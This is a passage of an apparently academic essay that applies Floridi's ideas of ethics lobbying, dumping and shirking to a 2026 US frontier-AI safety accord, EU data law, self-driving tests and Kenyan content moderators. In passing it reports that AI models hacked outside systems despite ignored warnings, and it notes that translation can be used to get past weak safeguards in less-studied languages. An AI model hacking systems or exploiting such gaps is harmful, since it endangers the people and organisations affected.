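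The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company committed to forming its internal team, hiring an external auditor and announcing a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards in place and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

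### How the accord does on Wagner's criteria

On its reported terms, the accord does best on independent oversight and falls short on most of the rest.

| Wagner's criterion | What the accord provides | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside participation | An agreement between six companies and the White House, with no reported role for other affected groups | Apparently not |
| Independent oversight | An external auditor and an independent board committee at each company | Partly |
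| Transparent decisions | Reports to the board, but no reported duty to publish them | Apparently not |
| Stable, justified standards | A list of risks, with the detailed standards still to come | Not yet |
| No substitute for rights | Terms about safety, with no reported mention of rights | Unclear |
| Relation to law | A remark that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but no reported rule for conflicts | Partly |

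Oversight is rated only "partly" because each company hires its own auditor and sets the controls that the auditor will examine. This still improves on the White House commitments of 2023, which came with no monitoring. Checking whether a company has hired an auditor by a certain date is easy, but judging the quality of the audit will be much harder unless the company publishes the results.

### The case for the accord and the case against

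In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulation standard, but says it leaves other questions of governance unanswered. Trump argued that the models are very complex and therefore hard for outsiders to inspect. Floridi had conceded in 2021 that self-regulation could in theory be faster and more agile than legislation, which matters in an industry that changes quickly. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

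There is also a good argument for a joint agreement over separate company policies. Four months before the accord, a Fortune article (2026) pointed out that a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. If six competitors all pay for auditors and safety teams, none is at a disadvantage to the others. But without enforcement, a signatory that quietly cuts corners gains an advantage over those that don't. Amazon and Microsoft also did not sign the accord.

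Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only robust legal liability, regulation and a change to the race between developers would reduce the risks. If a developer's model breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear much of the harm, while the board committee that reviews the developer's safety reports answers to shareholders. Liability would make the developer pay for at least some of that harm.

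AI companies already face some liability. Duball reports a class action against OpenAI in California over a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, in which the plaintiffs argue that the model's autonomy is no defence. Anthropic told prospective investors that it may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it is unclear which laws apply. Lawsuits can therefore pressure companies in a way the accord does not, but only after someone has suffered harm, and with uncertain results.

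News about OpenAI on the day of the signing supports both sides. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Critics can blame this on companies policing themselves, while defenders can reply that a board committee with direct access to the safety team is meant to catch ignored warnings. Whether a committee would do so depends on how independent its directors are and whether they would delay a product.

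### Is the accord ethics lobbying?

The accord clearly fills a role that law could have filled. Basu describes it as making industry self-regulation Washington's formal response to the recent safety failures. But Floridi's definition also requires that someone *exploit* ethics to avoid legislation, and there is little evidence that the companies did. Trump already opposed new federal rules, and Congress was already deadlocked. None of the reports describes a signatory citing the accord as a reason to reject a bill.

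The companies also differ in what they want. Basu calls Amodei the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, and Amodei, like Zuckerberg, stressed that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as finished work and praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Floridi allows that the lobbyist may be a public actor, so if anyone used the accord to make legislation seem unnecessary, it is more likely to have been the White House than Anthropic.

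Whether even that counts as ethics lobbying depends on whether the regulation is "good and necessary". Pascal thinks federal regulation is both. Someone who thinks it would slow down useful technology without making anyone safer will see the accord as companies doing more than the law requires. People have to settle this disagreement before they can apply the label, so the label can't settle it for them. It would be more practical to ask first whether a company is offering its ethics as a reason against a particular law, which outsiders can often check, and then to argue separately about whether the law is good. The first test would also catch companies with sound objections to a bad law, so meeting it could not count as malpractice by itself.

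A proposal from June 2026 shows how hard it can be to judge what counts as ethics lobbying. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes a blueprint from a frontier developer, apparently OpenAI, for a federal law that would adopt the content of recent and pending laws in California, New York and Illinois, and then override the states. It would also strengthen the federal centre that evaluates frontier models. A company that asks for binding rules is not avoiding legislation, and one national law may well be clearer than many state ones. But the states would lose the power to go further, so a lot would depend on how strong the federal law was. If companies then cited the accord to argue for a weaker federal law, that would be a much clearer case of ethics lobbying than the accord itself.

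## Ethics dumping and shirking, or lower standards for some places and people

Laws and ethical standards differ from country to country. A company can exploit these differences through ethics dumping, in which it exports research and then imports the results.

Floridi compares the import to the trade in genetically modified crops, because countries often ban farmers from growing these crops but let shops sell imported ones. The comparison is imperfect, because a country that bans the crops to protect its own fields from contamination can buy them from abroad without contradicting itself. But a company that trains face-recognition software on people's faces without a proper legal basis wrongs those people wherever they live.

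Floridi thinks importing the results of unacceptable research is harder to police than exporting the research, because the import is "fuzzier, less visibly problematic". An ethics committee can reject a research proposal, but a customer who buys a finished algorithm usually can't tell whose data went into it, and several firms in different countries may have worked on it. The EU also buys much of its AI from the USA and China, so Europeans can end up using the results of unacceptable research that no European exported.

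To limit the export of unethical research, public bodies can attach ethical conditions to the research they fund, which Floridi thinks the EU does well. But private companies do much of the research on digital technology, and they can move it to a country with weaker ethical requirements. To limit the import of the results, he proposes certifying where digital products come from, so that governments and other buyers can consider their origin.

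### AI trained abroad under EU law

Floridi's example is less of a loophole than he suggests. The GDPR covers personal data that a company processes in the context of the activities of an EU office, even if the processing takes place and the people live outside the EU. An EU company that trains its algorithm on foreigners' faces would therefore often be breaking EU law. The real loophole arises when a separate company with no EU office trains an algorithm on the data of people in its own country and sells the finished product to a European buyer.

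In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, gave an opinion on AI models whose developers broke the GDPR during training. If personal data remains in the model and the same company uses it, the earlier breach may also make that use unlawful, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains. If a different company deploys the model, the Board recommends that it check where the data came from and whether a court or authority has found a breach, according to Legal 500's *Processing of Personal Data in the Context of Artificial Intelligence Models*. But if the developer has properly anonymised the model, the GDPR may not apply to its later use unless someone adds personal data again.

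Authorities can impose fines, and Fox Rothschild (2024), another law firm, notes that they can also order a company to erase the model where that is proportionate. Erasure is the stronger remedy against dumping because the company loses the product it hoped to bring home. However, the opinion concerns training that was unlawful under the GDPR. If the GDPR never applied to the training, there was no breach to carry over, however badly the developer treated people.

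The EU's AI Act covers imports more directly. It applies to companies anywhere that sell AI systems in the EU, and to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output. But most of its requirements concern whether the product is safe and accurate. The developer of a high-risk system must track where the training data came from and how people labelled it, but the Act sets no conditions on the labellers' pay or health care.

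Copyright is an exception. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. According to the preamble, this should hold wherever the training took place, so that nobody gains a competitive advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere. This is almost exactly an argument against dumping, though a preamble is not binding by itself. Lawmakers could have made the same argument for data workers, but did not. A separate EU directive will require very large companies to look for human rights abuses among their suppliers, but lawmakers have narrowed it and postponed it to 2029.

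### Self-driving tests in the USA

Floridi suggests that the development of self-driving cars in some US states may be a case of ethics dumping. He points out that the USA is not a party to the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which requires a driver to be in control at all times. He thinks this helps explain why most of the research, and most of the accidents and suffering that come with it, happen there.

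The legal contrast has since weakened. Since July 2022, an amendment has allowed an automated driving system to satisfy the requirement for a driver if it complies with national technical rules and traffic law. A 2021 German law allows driverless vehicles in approved areas. The contrast was not so clear in 2019 either, because the USA belongs to the older Geneva Convention of 1949, which also requires a driver.

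The bigger difficulty with calling this dumping is that an American company testing its cars in America isn't exporting the tests. If the tests are reckless, they are wrong for that reason, and the label adds nothing. A German carmaker that moved tests to Arizona because Germany thought them too dangerous would fit the definition much better.

Uber came close to ethics dumping within the USA. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of its self-driving test cars because the company would not apply for a testing permit. Uber took the cars to Arizona, which required no such permit. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. Uber also meant to use the technology in California, so the case involves exporting the testing and planning to import the results, although only across a state border.

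Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, has a very different record. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. This is Waymo's own analysis, but if it is even roughly right, the cities where it operates have become safer.

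On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a section closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. The ban is further evidence against calling Waymo's conduct ethics dumping, because companies that dump research look for places where nobody will stop them.

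### Shirking and misplaced responsibility

Ethics shirking means doing less "ethical work", such as respecting rights and honouring commitments, where the return seems low. It can happen outside research and within a single country.

Shirking is a kind of double standard, since a company treats similar people differently without a good reason. Floridi says most double standards come from bias, unfairness or selfish interest, but shirking comes from people thinking they can place their responsibility elsewhere. They do this most easily when that responsibility seems "distant, diminished, delegated, or distributed". For example, a manager in California may feel little responsibility for a worker in Nairobi who is employed by a contractor and does one small part of the work on a product that thousands of people build.

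Less bias would therefore not be enough to stop it. Floridi's remedy is an ethics of distributed responsibility, which he set out in *Faultless responsibility* (2016). It addresses harms that arise from many small actions, none of them wrong in itself. He proposed that everyone who helped cause such a harm should be fully responsible for it by default, whatever they intended, though individuals could then show that they should be excused. The idea resembles strict liability in law, under which a company can owe damages without being at fault. If everyone knows the rule beforehand, each participant has a reason to check what the others are doing.

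This works well against a large company that hides behind a contractor, but less well for people with little power, because a worker who labels data also helps cause what the finished system does. The worker could presumably be excused, but it seems wrong to start by holding the worker and the company equally responsible.

The word "mistakenly" in Floridi's definition is also a problem. If "return" means profit, the definition doesn't cover a company that correctly expects none. The definition works better if "return" means moral worth. Protecting a worker in Nairobi does as much good as protecting one in Dublin, so a company that thinks otherwise is mistaken, even if it is right about the profit.

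Floridi's explanation favours the moral reading, because the mistake he describes is about one's own responsibility and he doesn't mention profit. But even this reading leaves out a manager who knows the duty is real and neglects it. It would be simpler to drop "mistakenly" and treat the mistake as one common cause of shirking.

Floridi also sees the gig economy as a possible case of shirking within rich countries. When a ride-hailing company treats its drivers as independent businesses, they bear the cost of illness and of hours without passengers. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court decided that Uber's drivers were workers with a right to the minimum wage and paid holiday, partly because Uber set the fares and controlled much of how they worked. The court gave this control more weight than the contract's description of the drivers.

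### Moderators and data labellers in Kenya

Kenyan workers have been asking courts to look at control in the same way. Many of them worked for Sama, a Nairobi company that labels data for AI developers and used to moderate content for Facebook.

Billy Perrigo of Time reported in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023) that Sama's workers read and labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter to detect such text. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also had to cover its other costs. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for the workers' pay and mental health care.

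The moderators' conditions are known mainly from their sworn statements in a lawsuit against Meta, Sama and Majorel, the firm that took over the work. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true. Kenya Law's *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), an early ruling in the case, summarises them in detail.

One moderator, Mahlet Yilma Lemma, answered a 2019 advertisement for call centre agents that offered a salary of "USD500+", presumably a month. She says nobody told her at the interview that she would be moderating content. She had to handle 500 to 1,000 items a day, averaging no more than 60 seconds on each. Handling 1,000 items in an eight-hour day would leave less than 29 seconds for each, but moderators were instructed to watch the first and last 15 seconds of videos, which takes 30 seconds. In November 2019 she told her team leader that she was taking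 sleeping pills and asked for day shifts. She says she got them for one week. In October 2021 a psychiatrist diagnosed her with insomnia related to her working hours and recommended day shifts, but she says Sama made no substantial changes.

Another moderator reviewed footage of the war in Ethiopia, including mutilated bodies and people burning alive. She says that Sama's "wellness counsellors" were not qualified psychologists or psychiatrists, and that she could not discuss the work with her family because of a non-disclosure agreement.

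The companies reject these claims. Sama said it had always followed Kenyan law and provided mental health services (Sowetan, 2023). Its lawyer argued that the moderators had produced only one medical report, for insomnia (Kenya Law, *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others*, 2024). Meta mainly argued that it did not employ the moderators and that Kenyan courts had no authority over a foreign company with no operations in Kenya.

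The courts have rejected the argument about authority but have not settled who was responsible. In *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, Nothias traces the litigation to May 2022, when the former moderator Daniel Motaung sued Meta and Sama. More than 180 others sued in March 2023, after Sama announced that it would end the work and their jobs. That June a judge found that Meta was the moderators' true employer, partly because they used Facebook's own software, and ordered the companies to provide proper psychiatric care.

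In September 2024 the Court of Appeal confirmed that the moderators could sue Meta in Kenya. In a separate decision it set aside the June 2023 orders on working conditions, because the judge had issued final orders at a preliminary stage (NTV Kenya's *Court of Appeal rules Meta can be sued in Kenyan courts*). The appeal judges thought it unfair to order psychiatric care and restrict redundancies before hearing the companies' side (Muthoni, 2024, *Loss and win for Meta and moderators*).

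The case was still moving towards a full hearing in 2026. In April the labour court ordered Meta director Laura O'Hanlon to appear for cross-examination on her statement that Meta was not involved in hiring or dismissing moderators (Capital Business (2026), in *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives*). In November The Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation, called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*).

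The moderators' case is a poor example of dumping. Moderating posts is not research, and Facebook also used contractors for the same work in the USA. In 2020 it agreed to pay $52 million to settle US moderators' claims of psychological harm. The labelling for OpenAI is a better example, since it was part of developing a product that OpenAI sold around the world. Whether it was dumping depends on whether the same treatment would have been acceptable in the USA. The pay was far below the US minimum wage, but prices are also lower in Kenya, so inadequate mental health care would be stronger evidence than the wage.

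Shirking fits the moderators' case better if their account is accurate. Nothias says they want support similar to what Facebook offers in other countries, so they are complaining about a double standard. Meta's defence also relies on distance and delegation. But a legal defence doesn't prove shirking, because a company can deny employing people and still make sure they get good care.

Workers can also suffer when outsiders object to their conditions. In February 2026, Sama employees told two Swedish newspapers that they had been labelling footage from Meta's smart glasses, including footage of people having sex and using the toilet. One worker quoted by Fortune (2026) doubted that the people filmed knew. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw* reports that Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months later, and that Sama issued redundancy notices to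 1,108 people.

Meta said Sama did not meet its standards, which Sama disputes. A Kenyan workers' organisation alleges that Meta left because staff had spoken out, according to Sigmalive's *Meta layoffs after smart glasses explicit footage claims*. Either way, a customer that simply leaves does nothing for the people who did the work. This is a good reason to prefer Floridi's distributed responsibility, which would keep Meta answerable for their treatment, over boycotting products that Kenyan workers helped to make.

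### Weaker protection in smaller languages

Companies can also shirk their duties to users. In a third Kenyan lawsuit, two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan rights group, accuse Meta of amplifying hatred on Facebook during the war in Tigray from 2020 to 2022. Abrham Meareg, one of the Ethiopians, is the son of a chemistry professor. Gunmen killed the professor three weeks after the first Facebook post inciting people against him. The petitioners want Meta to employ enough moderators who know the local languages and cultures.

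According to *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026), Facebook preferred milder measures to deleting hateful posts, to avoid reducing user engagement. If so, Facebook may have judged the commercial return correctly, and its choice would count as shirking only under the moral reading of Floridi's definition. The court has not yet decided the case.

Language models have a similar problem. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong et al., 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers and found that safety research concentrates heavily on English, while even other major languages get little attention. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that government testers from countries including Singapore, Japan and Kenya compared two models in ten languages, among them Swahili and Telugu. The strength of the safeguards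 varied with the language and the type of harm. The reliability of automated grading varied too, so a company that relies on it may not notice a weakness.

Some of this gap is innocent, because developers have much less text to train on in some languages and fewer qualified people to check the answers. But hiring speakers and writing tests costs money, and a language whose speakers buy few subscriptions brings in little to pay for this work.

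Here a company may be mistaken even about its own interests. Anyone can use a translation tool, so a weakness in one language can help speakers of other languages get around a model's safeguards. A developer that saves money on safeguards in a small language may therefore also be weakening protection in its largest markets. This would be shirking on either reading of "mistakenly", and better information might stop it. The company has no such commercial reason to prevent harms that stay within the smaller language community, such as bad medical advice in Tigrinya. It could still test the model in that language before offering it to those users, and warn them if the safeguards are weaker.
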